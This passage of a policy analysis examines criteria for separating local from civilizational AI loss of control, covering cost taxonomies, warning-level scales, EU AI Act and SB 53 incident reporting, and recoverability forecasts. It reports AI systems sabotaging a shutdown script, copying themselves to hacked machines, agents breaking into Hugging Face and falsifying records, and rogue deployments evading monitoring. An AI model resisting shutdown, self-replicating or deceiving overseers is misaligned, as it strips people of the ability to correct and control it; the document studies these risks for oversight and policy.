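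The $1.4 billion figure is based on a 2011 risk assessment led by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that amount for inflation. For floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the department's threshold was $100 million. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the damage would therefore exceed the department's threshold for infrastructure, but Stix and colleagues would class the event as a Deviation.

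The table shows some of their estimates, with scores calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself onto hacked computers and steals money | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI systems that run power grids cause three months of blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
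| A security system locks people out of infrastructure across the US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An engineered virus kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues had to guess at much of this. For the email assistant, they assumed that another 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder, and multiplied that number by $2,305 in yearly medical costs. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each human life at $50,000.

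These guesses affect one of the study's main findings, that researchers use "loss of control" only for events above the national threshold. If the email assistant had made one American in five hundred anxious instead of one in a hundred, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion, and one of the twelve scenarios would have fallen below the threshold. A footnote in the study gives the lowest cost as $30 billion, but the estimates in the appendix for both the email assistant and the thefts are far lower.

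The middle category is also very wide. Its most expensive events could cost nearly 400,000 times as much as its cheapest, so it includes both an email program that makes people nervous and a plague that kills 2.4 billion people.

### One price for two questions

Stix and colleagues graph twelve scenarios by severity and persistence, but they use the same cost estimate for both. All twelve therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph contains no more information than a list of the cost estimates. It cannot show that an event was terrible but brief, or minor but permanent.

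They did this because the works they reviewed rarely discuss how hard the harm would be to interrupt, and because longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent but consider them nearly so for these twelve scenarios. That may be true on average, but the hardest cases for a line based on recoverability are those where the harm is severe but brief, or mild but persistent.

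Suppose an AI system makes trades that destroy $100 billion in an hour, and its operator then switches it off. It scores 75 for persistence, although stopping it took one person and one command. Now suppose that copies of a weak model spread to computers around the world, do $1 million of damage and can never be removed. They score 41, which makes them a Deviation, a category for events that are easy to contain. If Stix and colleagues had scored persistence separately, for example by the time and effort needed to stop the harm, these two events would have been in opposite corners of their graph.

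Pricing also shaped what counts as Strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe it as harm from which no future action would let society recover, which is close to irreversibility. But the only examples they price are extinctions, and they left human disempowerment out of the study because its outcome is too uncertain. Two of the extinction scenarios come from philosophers who were writing about disempowerment more broadly. Leonard Dung wrote about permanent disempowerment, in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and thought extinction its most likely form. Joseph Carlsmith described extinction as one route to disempowerment. The study prices both scenarios as extinction. Its graph does not include a world in which people live comfortably under AI systems that they can never redirect, although this is the clearest example of a loss that is irreversible without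 being deadly. Stix and colleagues list how to quantify such a loss as an open question.

Chin and colleagues criticize work on the subject, including the study, for not defining control. Severity measures harm and persistence measures how hard the harm is to stop, but neither shows whether a society can still choose its goals and reach them.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that none of their boundaries is exact, and in their summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* they call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They also say that cost may not be the best measure and that an event can move from one category to another as it unfolds. They suspect that extinction is overrepresented because it is so easy to price.

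Even an approximate taxonomy has one clear advantage over a line based only on irreversibility, because it can have a separate middle category for huge but temporary losses. Stix and colleagues would class the twenty-year loss of control as Bounded, in the same category as the worst pandemics, and not as local.

### A worldwide failure that people could repair

Breadth is an obvious alternative, since a civilizational loss by definition affects humanity as a whole. Officials can also often see breadth early. If hospitals and airports on several continents report the same failure, officials can tell that something large has happened before they know whether it can be reversed.

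The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows why breadth alone is not enough to separate local from civilizational loss of control. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for Windows computers, and the failure reached much of the world within hours. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. No AI agent caused the outage, but an AI system with the same access could cause a similar one.

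CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed often could not download the correction, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a single file. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected software was running again. The work was tedious, but technicians knew what to do and nothing resisted their efforts. Dividing incidents by geographical breadth would put this outage near the top, even though it was among the most recoverable.

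The outage also shows that repair can be slow and expensive even when persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, is low. Withdrawing the update kept more computers from failing, so by their definition the outage persisted for little more than an hour, although many organisations took days to restore the computers that had already failed. The insurance analysts Parametrix put the direct losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion. That loss scores 66 on Stix and colleagues' scale, so an AI system that caused the same outage would have caused a Bounded loss of control.

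Judging by breadth can also make a serious loss of control look small. An AI system that is secretly preparing a pandemic may occupy one data centre and disrupt nothing outside it until the pandemic starts. Stix and colleagues note that a Strict loss of control would affect every country but could begin with events in only one or a few. An official who waited for an incident to spread before taking it seriously would miss the period when it was easiest to stop.

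As with the Conficker worm, much of the difficulty disappears if breadth describes the loss of control instead of the spread of a fault. It could be measured by how many countries could still run their electricity, payments and food supply without the AI system. If none could, the loss would be as broad as possible, even if the system ran in a single building. This breadth is harder to observe than where computers have crashed, because a country may discover that it needs the system only when it tries to manage without it.

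### One embedded system or ten thousand copies

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defines loss of control as involving "one or more" AI systems outside anyone's control, so its definition doesn't depend on the number of systems. But there is a case for counting them. Staff can switch off one agent on one server, but if an agent has copied itself to ten thousand machines, somebody has to find every copy. Many agents can also divide up a task, as about 700 of OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face.

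Two of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced suggest the opposite. In the first, taken from Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, companies and agencies across the United States adopt the same AI security system. It begins to treat human delay as a danger and locks administrators out, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. When people try to take it offline, it survives in backups and in firmware, the software built into devices. In the second, from Rohin Shah and colleagues, an AI system hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars and harass anyone who tries to stop them. Stix and colleagues put the cost of the first scenario at $13.3 trillion and the second at $3 billion.

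The exact ratio means little, because the cost estimate for the embedded system is based on an imagined Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria striking the entire United States, while the estimate for the copies includes only the stolen money. But the reason for the difference is sound. A single system can do more damage than thousands of others if more people depend on it. It may also be harder to remove, even if everyone knows where it is, because switching it off would stop the hospitals and ports that depend on it.

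For copies that spread by themselves, the starting number matters less than whether defenders remove them faster than they multiply. Suppose 10,000 copies of a weak model are running on other people's computers. Each month defenders remove 60% of them, and every survivor makes one new copy. The total shrinks by a fifth each month, to 8,000 after the first, and the last copy disappears after about three and a half years. Starting with 100 copies, this would take 21 months, about half as long. If defenders remove only 40% each month, the total grows by a fifth each month, and ten copies become 10,000 in a little over three years.

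It is also unclear what to count. A company may run a thousand agents that all use the same model on its own servers, where one engineer can stop them with one command. Ten agents on the private computers of ten people in different countries would need ten separate interventions, perhaps with ten court orders. It would be more useful to count the independent actions needed to stop all the systems and the people who would have to agree to them. But these counts measure how hard recovery would be, so counting systems this way is itself a test of recoverability.

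### When does a long loss become a permanent one?

A time limit seems the easiest criterion to apply, because duration is easy to measure. A government could decide, for example, that any loss of control lasting more than 30 days was grave enough to justify emergency powers. This would at least include the twenty-year loss.

Another argument for counting duration is that harm accumulates. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues take from a story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, people shut down a network of automated companies that they can no longer direct, which leads to decades of hardship. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $16.7 trillion by assuming that world output drops by 15%, as it did in the first three years of the Great Depression. They call this extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, the cost would be $334 trillion, more than 60% of the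 cost they assign to human extinction, even though people would eventually recover.

A time limit measures irreversibility if it marks when people will lose something they need for recovery. For example, an eight-year limit does this if the last engineers who can run a power grid by hand will retire in eight years. A 30-day limit that a committee chose because it is a round number is only a substitute for irreversibility, since the chance of recovery doesn't change on the thirty-first day.

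Duration would give the wrong answer too often to be a useful substitute for irreversibility. The Claude Opus 4.6 intrusion spanned the longest period of any known incident of 2026, but the agent was inactive for nearly all of that time. An AI system might also copy itself within an hour to machines that nobody can trace. That loss of control would be irreversible on the first day, but it would not meet a 30-day limit until a month later.

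How long an incident has lasted is evidence about whether it is recoverable, provided that people have spent that time trying to regain control. Suppose that one of 100 incidents is irreversible, and that defenders end half of the remaining recoverable ones each day. At first, each incident has a 1% chance of being irreversible. After seven days, fewer than one recoverable incident remains on average, so an incident that has lasted that long has a 56% chance of being irreversible. After ten days, the chance is 91%.

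These percentages depend on how common irreversible incidents are. If only one in 10,000 were irreversible, ten days of failing to end an incident would raise the chance that it is irreversible to just 9%. The percentages also depend on defenders being equally good at ending all ordinary incidents, which is unlikely. Long failure to end an incident is therefore a reason to suspect that it is irreversible, but no fixed number of days can prove it. Time when nobody was looking is not evidence of irreversibility, and it makes up most of the long delays of 2026.

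### Levels of warning

All these criteria can be applied only once there is an event to grade. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, aims to raise the alarm earlier. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The method starts with a list of indicators, which are types of behaviour that would be worrying if observed. Documented cases are called indications.

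Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, drift in a model's behaviour, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Indications then raise or lower the warning level on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What places a situation there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any of the indicators |
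| 1 | Indications occur only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
| 3 | Incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur together, or the behaviour becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in one case, AI systems strategically conceal what they do, or harm is measurable |
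| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, including containment, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The main advantage is that somebody can raise the level before anything terrible happens. In experiments by Palisade Research, for instance, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Nobody was harmed, so a line based on damage or recovery would exclude the result, but it indicates self-preservation, which is enough for Level 1. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in large-scale use, so a warning at that point could come too late.

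However, the levels are hard to apply consistently. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level, but their examples of goal misgeneralization included insecure code. They cited an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code. Programmers worldwide use AI to write code, so this looks like a consistent pattern in real use, which is a sign of Level 3. If insecure code is enough to reach Level 3, then reaching it is weak evidence that AI systems are escaping control.

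The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, rated that summer's incidents Level 2 on the grounds that the behaviour had moved from tests to real systems and that all the cases involved the same indicator, unauthorized acquisition of resources. But it also found goal misgeneralization in the Hugging Face attack, which makes two indicators in that case, and deception and manipulation in the most serious AISI case, which makes three. The scale lists two indicators together under Level 3 and three under Level 4.

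The institute could answer that Level 4 requires several signs at once and that AISI had found no harm. The scale's wording allows that reading, because it joins some conditions with "and/or" and separates others only with semicolons. A rating below Level 3 is harder to defend. When the organisation that designed a scale rates an event lower than the scale's wording suggests, officials in a crisis will probably disagree about the rating too.

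Even the scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues takes recoverability into account. It marks a threshold above which a loss of control is "beyond reversible intervention", meaning that people can make the systems safe again only by destructive measures. Such a loss is extremely costly to undo but not irreversible, so the threshold is closer to the February 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues than to a line at permanent loss.

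The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also focuses on behaviour. According to Chin and colleagues, it describes loss of control in terms of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a page about the centre's work, lists a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" from February 2026, which is meant to find and analyse troubling real-world autonomous behaviour. Such an observatory would record small incidents that other criteria exclude, including the early signs that Stix and colleagues worry about missing, but it could miss passive loss of control, which may involve no scheming.

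### Drawing the line at dangerous conditions

One can also draw a line at the conditions that make a loss of control possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems must be able to undermine human control and must use that ability, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought existing systems were still well short of the necessary capabilities.

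*The Loss of Control Playbook* develops this approach with the concept of a "state of vulnerability". Society enters this state once at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People may create this state deliberately, by giving a capable system control of something important, or the system may expand its own access without permission.

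This line takes account of danger that has not yet caused harm. A country whose power grid depends on an AI system that has never failed has suffered no loss, but it is in a worse position than a country that could switch to human operators tomorrow. The playbook compares every change in such a system or its surroundings to another roll of the dice. If the chance of a trigger were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40%. A long period without incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

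But the state of vulnerability covers both Bounded and Strict losses, so it does not distinguish a survivable catastrophe from an unsurvivable one. It also depends on what a trigger could "realistically" cause, which experts disagree about. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) examined the components of loss of control separately and found only weak plausibility for most of them. It advises policymakers to treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. That advice is sensible, but it gives officials no threshold for declaring a society vulnerable.

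Better measurement might help. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) presents a method for predicting the risk from individual AI systems, whereas earlier work could only study a loss of control after it had happened. It finds that two systems with the same overall risk score can be dangerous for different reasons, which may call for different remedies. Stix and colleagues' graph has the same problem with outcomes, since the same cost can represent a brief disaster or a lasting nuisance.

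Of these alternatives, breadth of lost control is the most useful addition to irreversibility, because it identifies losses that are worldwide but temporary. Officials cannot use warning signs and dangerous conditions to classify an event that has already happened, but they can use them to decide when to prepare, while doing so still takes few resources.

| Criterion | What it measures | When people can know it | What it misclassifies |
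|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Whether any available action would restore control | Often uncertain until someone has tried | Treats twenty years without control as local, and a permanent but minor infection as civilizational |
| Cost | The size of the harm | Roughly during an event, better afterwards | Misses a comfortable life under AI systems that nobody can redirect |
| Persistence | How hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process | During attempts to stop them | Underrates events that are easy to stop but slow to repair |
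| Geographical breadth | How far the failure has spread | Early, if people report failures | Overrates the CrowdStrike outage and underrates a grave threat in one data centre |
| Breadth of lost control | How many societies can no longer decide and act | Through drills beforehand, or during an event | Treats a brief worldwide loss like a permanent one |
| Number of systems | How many AI systems are out of control | Once someone has found them all | Overrates many weak copies and underrates one system that everyone depends on |
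| Duration | How long the loss has lasted | A minimum during the event, the total only afterwards | Overrates incidents that nobody noticed and underrates a permanent loss on its first day |
| Warning signs | Worrying behaviour by AI systems | Before serious harm, if someone is watching | Misses passive loss and can include ordinary faults such as insecure code |
| State of vulnerability | Whether one trigger could cause a serious loss | Before an event, but experts may disagree | Groups recoverable disasters with permanent ones |

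## What happens when a law makes irreversibility a threshold?

The European Union's AI Act uses irreversibility as a threshold for reporting incidents. Under Article 3(49), "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, counts as a "serious incident". So do a death or serious harm to someone's health, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption.

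Lawmakers wrote these provisions so that regulators would hear about harm early, not to distinguish civilizational from local loss of control. The provisions concern damage, which can be irreversible even after people regain control of the AI system. If nobody can redirect an AI system but it runs the grid without a fault, its provider has nothing to report. The Act is still a good test of whether people can apply the word "irreversible" by a deadline.

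### What counts as irreversible

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, is meant to clarify them. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives by cutting off basic supplies, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. The last criterion would cover almost any long power cut.

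To decide whether a disruption is also irreversible, a provider should consider whether:

- someone must rebuild physical infrastructure, or the incident has destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- water, soil or air is contaminated;
- essential records, such as patient data, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them;
- a critical site, such as a rail junction or power substation, is permanently disabled and would take years to repair or replace;
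- a satellite is lost, since replacing one typically takes years.

Several of these losses are recoverable in the ordinary sense. A company that can replace a substation in three years knows roughly what recovery will take. The Commission's "irreversible" is therefore closer to the "extremely costly" recovery in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition than to a loss that nobody can undo. This broader meaning is sensible because a literal reading would exclude nearly everything except lost records and lasting contamination.

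But the looser meaning has no clear boundary. Suppose an incident destroys a transformer and a replacement takes eight months to arrive. The transformer is specialised equipment that is not readily available, which suggests that the disruption is irreversible, but eight months is well short of the years that the Commission mentions for a substation. The draft does not rank these considerations or explain how many must apply.

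### Day two and day sixty

In a hypothetical case set in March 2029, a vendor's AI system is protecting a city's substations from overload. It misreads a sensor and sends too much current through six large transformers, which overheat and shut down. Staff switch the system off after twenty minutes and tell the vendor the same day. Nobody is hurt, but 300,000 people now get electricity for only a few hours a day.

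On day two, the disruption is plainly serious, but nobody knows whether it is irreversible. Engineers have to drain the oil from the transformers, inspect them and attempt a repair, which will take until day sixty. If the repair works, normal supply will resume at once. If it fails, the company will have to order new transformers and wait two years for them.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should submit an initial report within the two days, even if it is incomplete. The vendor could describe the AI system and the blackout, explain why the system probably caused it, and state that the condition of the transformers is unknown. It must also start investigating immediately and inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

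A vendor's lawyer could read Article 73 more strictly. The two-day period starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, and a disruption counts as one under this heading only if it is irreversible. On that reading, the vendor does not become aware of a serious incident until day sixty. A lawyer could go further and argue that a disruption that ends after two years was never irreversible. The table shows what the vendor would owe under this heading on each reading.

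| Reading | Day 2, outcome unknown | Day 60, repair works | Day 60, repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's draft | An initial report | Nothing new, except to complete the report | Nothing new, except to complete the report |
| The deadline starts once the provider knows that the disruption is irreversible | Nothing | Nothing | A report by day 62 |
| "Irreversible" means that nobody can ever undo it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

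The delay matters most to other cities that use the same system. An authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It would have to act by day nine if the vendor sent an initial report on day two, but could wait until day 69 if the report came on day 62, and the same fault could burn out transformers elsewhere in the meantime. Under the strict readings, the vendor would not have to report the disruption at all if the repair worked.

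Other parts of the definition would close some of this gap. Transformers that no longer work may count as serious harm to property, which the vendor would have to report within 15 days. Under the draft, such harm is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. But permanence is one of the factors here too, so the vendor could again argue that it should wait before reporting.

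The gap would remain if the AI system had locked the operators out of their controls for sixty days without breaking anything or hurting anyone. The city would have had two months of power cuts, but once engineers restored the software, a strict reader of the law could say that no serious incident had occurred. A line based on irreversibility has the same problem, on a larger scale, with a vast but temporary loss of control.

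### Who would have to report the blackout?

Another part of the draft might exempt the vendor from reporting the blackout even if the transformers were beyond repair. Some EU laws already require operators of critical infrastructure to report disruptions. To avoid duplication, the Commission says that incidents involving AI systems used in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure need to be reported under Article 73 only if they breach fundamental rights. Its examples include an AI system that systematically cuts off power to poor neighbourhoods.

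That is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same draft. There the Commission says that a severe disruption that an operator has reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. The two passages would be consistent if the exemption applied only to operators that already report under other laws, and not to outside vendors. But the draft exempts whole categories of AI systems without making that distinction.

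The same gap might exist for a hospital network. If the AI system that disabled it were a medical device, Article 73 would likewise require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Power grids and hospitals are two of the most obvious places to expect a serious and irreversible disruption, so these exemptions could mean that the two-day rule rarely applies.

NIS2 requires an operator to report an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or could do so, whether or not the harm is reversible. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The company in the example would therefore send its first warning within a day, whatever the state of the transformers. But that warning would go to cybersecurity authorities. Unless they passed it on, the authority supervising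 the AI vendor might not learn that the same product was running in other cities.

### A duty that nobody yet has to perform

The example is set in 2029 because the duty has no practical effect yet. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission explained to member states, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that label affect nobody until then.

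Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs an AI system in autumn 2027 and never significantly changes its design could run it for decades without the vendor ever having to file a report under Article 73.

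The guidance is also unfinished. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the final version was expected to apply from August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the consultation page, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The instruction to report before anyone knows whether a disruption is irreversible is so far only a proposal. Even the final version would only be guidance, and a court could read the Act more strictly. The postponement at least gives the Commission time to resolve the contradiction over critical infrastructure before a company can rely on the contradiction.

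### Five days for a breach

Separate rules already apply to the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice sets the deadlines. It keeps the two-day deadline for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and the ten-day deadline for a death. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists the other deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

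The five-day deadline suits the incidents of 2026 much better than the two-day one. None of those incidents irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, but many were breaches. A company can recognise a breach without predicting how long the damage will last. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the Act probably did not apply, because it exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes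 from a test that was supposed to be contained. For incidents like this one, whether a law covers unreleased models matters more than whether it mentions irreversibility.

The Code's deadlines also leave a gap for misbehaviour without harm. In the German case, AI agents hijacked a wiki, but nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. TNW points out that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. The Code defines loss of control broadly, but loss of control alone triggers none of these deadlines. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the Commission can also request information. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

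### Deaths and dollars in California

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user, but the definition does not use irreversibility as a criterion.

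Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
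- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not define loss of control and makes it reportable only when someone is hurt. In the transformer example, the vendor would not have to report a loss of control on day two or day sixty to California, even if it had developed the system's underlying model itself and the law covered that model. If a technician burned a hand while shutting the system down, the vendor might have to file a report within 15 days. A burn is easy to verify but has no bearing on whether people can regain control.

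LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way. It finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face attack had to be reported under any of the three laws. Since nobody was hurt, the answer probably depends on the rule about deception. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents got around OpenAI's monitoring when they falsified some of their records.

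| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must someone judge irreversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Code of Practice | A cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| NIS2 | A severe disruption of services, actual or possible | 24 hours for a warning | No |
| SB 53 | A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |

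Because SB 53 doesn't use irreversibility as a threshold, companies and officials can apply its test soon after an event by counting injuries and estimating repair costs. But the test misses permanent losses of control that hurt nobody. If copies of a model spread to computers from which nobody could remove them, the developer might not have to report it until someone was injured or the damage passed $1 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk also fits gradual disempowerment poorly because it refers to a single incident.

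The AI Act's threshold, by contrast, requires the fastest reports for irreversible damage and spares authorities a report about every brief outage. But the word "serious" already excludes most brief outages, so adding "irreversible" does little more to prevent excessive reporting, and it makes the shortest deadline depend on the fact that takes longest to establish. Reporting too much also does fairly little harm to companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing.

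EU law on environmental crime uses irreversibility better, treating reversibility as one of several factors in judging how serious the damage is, alongside its extent, its duration and the original state of the environment. Article 73 could work similarly if it required a first report on any severe disruption within two days and an assessment of irreversibility later. The vendor would then have to report the blackout by day two, however the article is read, and add on day sixty what the engineers had learned about the transformers.

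## Can recoverability be judged before an event or only after it?

By day sixty, the engineers in the transformer example know whether the damage is permanent, because they have opened the transformers and tried to repair them. After a loss of control of AI, people may never learn whether the loss is permanent. If they regain control, they will know it was not, but while they are still trying, they cannot tell whether they will ever succeed.

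### What hindsight can confirm

The society described earlier spends twenty years under AI systems it cannot redirect and then regains control. By year nineteen, every attempt to regain control has failed, and most of the people who once ran things without AI have retired or died. An observer at that point would have good reason to call the loss irreversible, but would be wrong. Another society with the same nineteen-year history might never recover, so a record of failure cannot prove, at any date, that a loss is irreversible. Years of failure make a permanent loss more likely, but a single later success would show that the loss was reversible.

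People can sometimes be sure in advance that something is irreversible because they understand how it works. Bengio and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the risks from a model spread irreversibly once its developer releases the weights. The developer can know this before the release, since nobody can recall files that strangers have downloaded. But the developer can be sure only that the copies will remain. Whether society can still decide and act despite them depends on what people do afterwards.

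Extinction is the only civilizational loss that would be permanent beyond doubt, and no one would survive to record it. If officials sorted a register of past events by whether they were reversible, they would find local losses and unresolved cases, but never a confirmed civilizational loss. They therefore could not use the register to learn what the early stages of such a loss look like.

Recovery is easier to confirm, though some doubt can remain. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the virus's longest usual incubation period. No similar waiting period exists for an AI system that may have left copies behind, because a program can stay dormant for years. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do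 it unless the damage had been close to existential. Without that replacement, officials have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Later discoveries can also change the record of what happened. Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search because it wanted to disclose its incidents quickly. It found the test runs that included the January intrusion only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

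Reconstructions of AI incidents may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI relies on oversight to track what agents are doing and to understand incidents afterward. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how investigations may become harder. If they do, a company's announcement that it has regained control will deserve less confidence than it does now.

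Even when we are certain that a society recovered, we may not know how likely the recovery was. Engineers can estimate how likely a model was to stop by rerunning it from the moment before it stopped and counting how often it stops again, but they can't do this with a society.

### Recoverability as a probability

Before an event, it is more useful to ask how likely people are to regain control within a given time and with losses below a given level. The answer depends on what the AI system can do and how well society has prepared. The probability of irreversibility is the chance that people never regain control, however long they try and whatever losses they accept.

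Suppose analysts estimate that one society has a 30% chance of regaining control within a month and a 98% chance of ever doing so. For another society, the estimates are 60% and 90%. The second society is twice as likely to recover within a month, but its risk of permanent loss is 10%, compared with 2% for the first. An emergency planner might prefer the second society's position, while someone concerned with humanity's long-term future would prefer the first.

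Analysts can break such an estimate into steps. The table does this for the 30% figure, using invented numbers. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the loss in time | 0.9 | Past delays in detection, tests of monitoring |
| Officials agree on a response | 0.8 | Response exercises |
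| The response contains the AI system | 0.7 | Tests of what AI systems can do, studies of shutdown measures |
| People manage without the system until they have removed the threat | 0.6 | Drills in which staff work without it |

Each step is more likely to succeed than to fail, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30. If drills raised the last step's chance of success to 0.9, the chance that all four succeed would rise to 0.45.

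Preparation can make a loss of control recoverable, and therefore local rather than civilizational, even if the AI system stays the same. Gruetzemacher hopes to achieve this by making impossible recoveries merely very costly. But preparation also makes forecasts hard to check. Suppose analysts warn a government that it probably could not recover from the failure of the AI system that runs its ports. The government trains crews to run the ports by hand, the system fails, and the ports reopen in two weeks. Critics will say that the analysts exaggerated, although the ports may have reopened only because the government acted on the warning. A forecast of recoverability should therefore include its date and the preparations it assumes.

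### What people can find out in advance

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to forecasting recoverability. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand different levels of security and monitoring. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

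In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But it said they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

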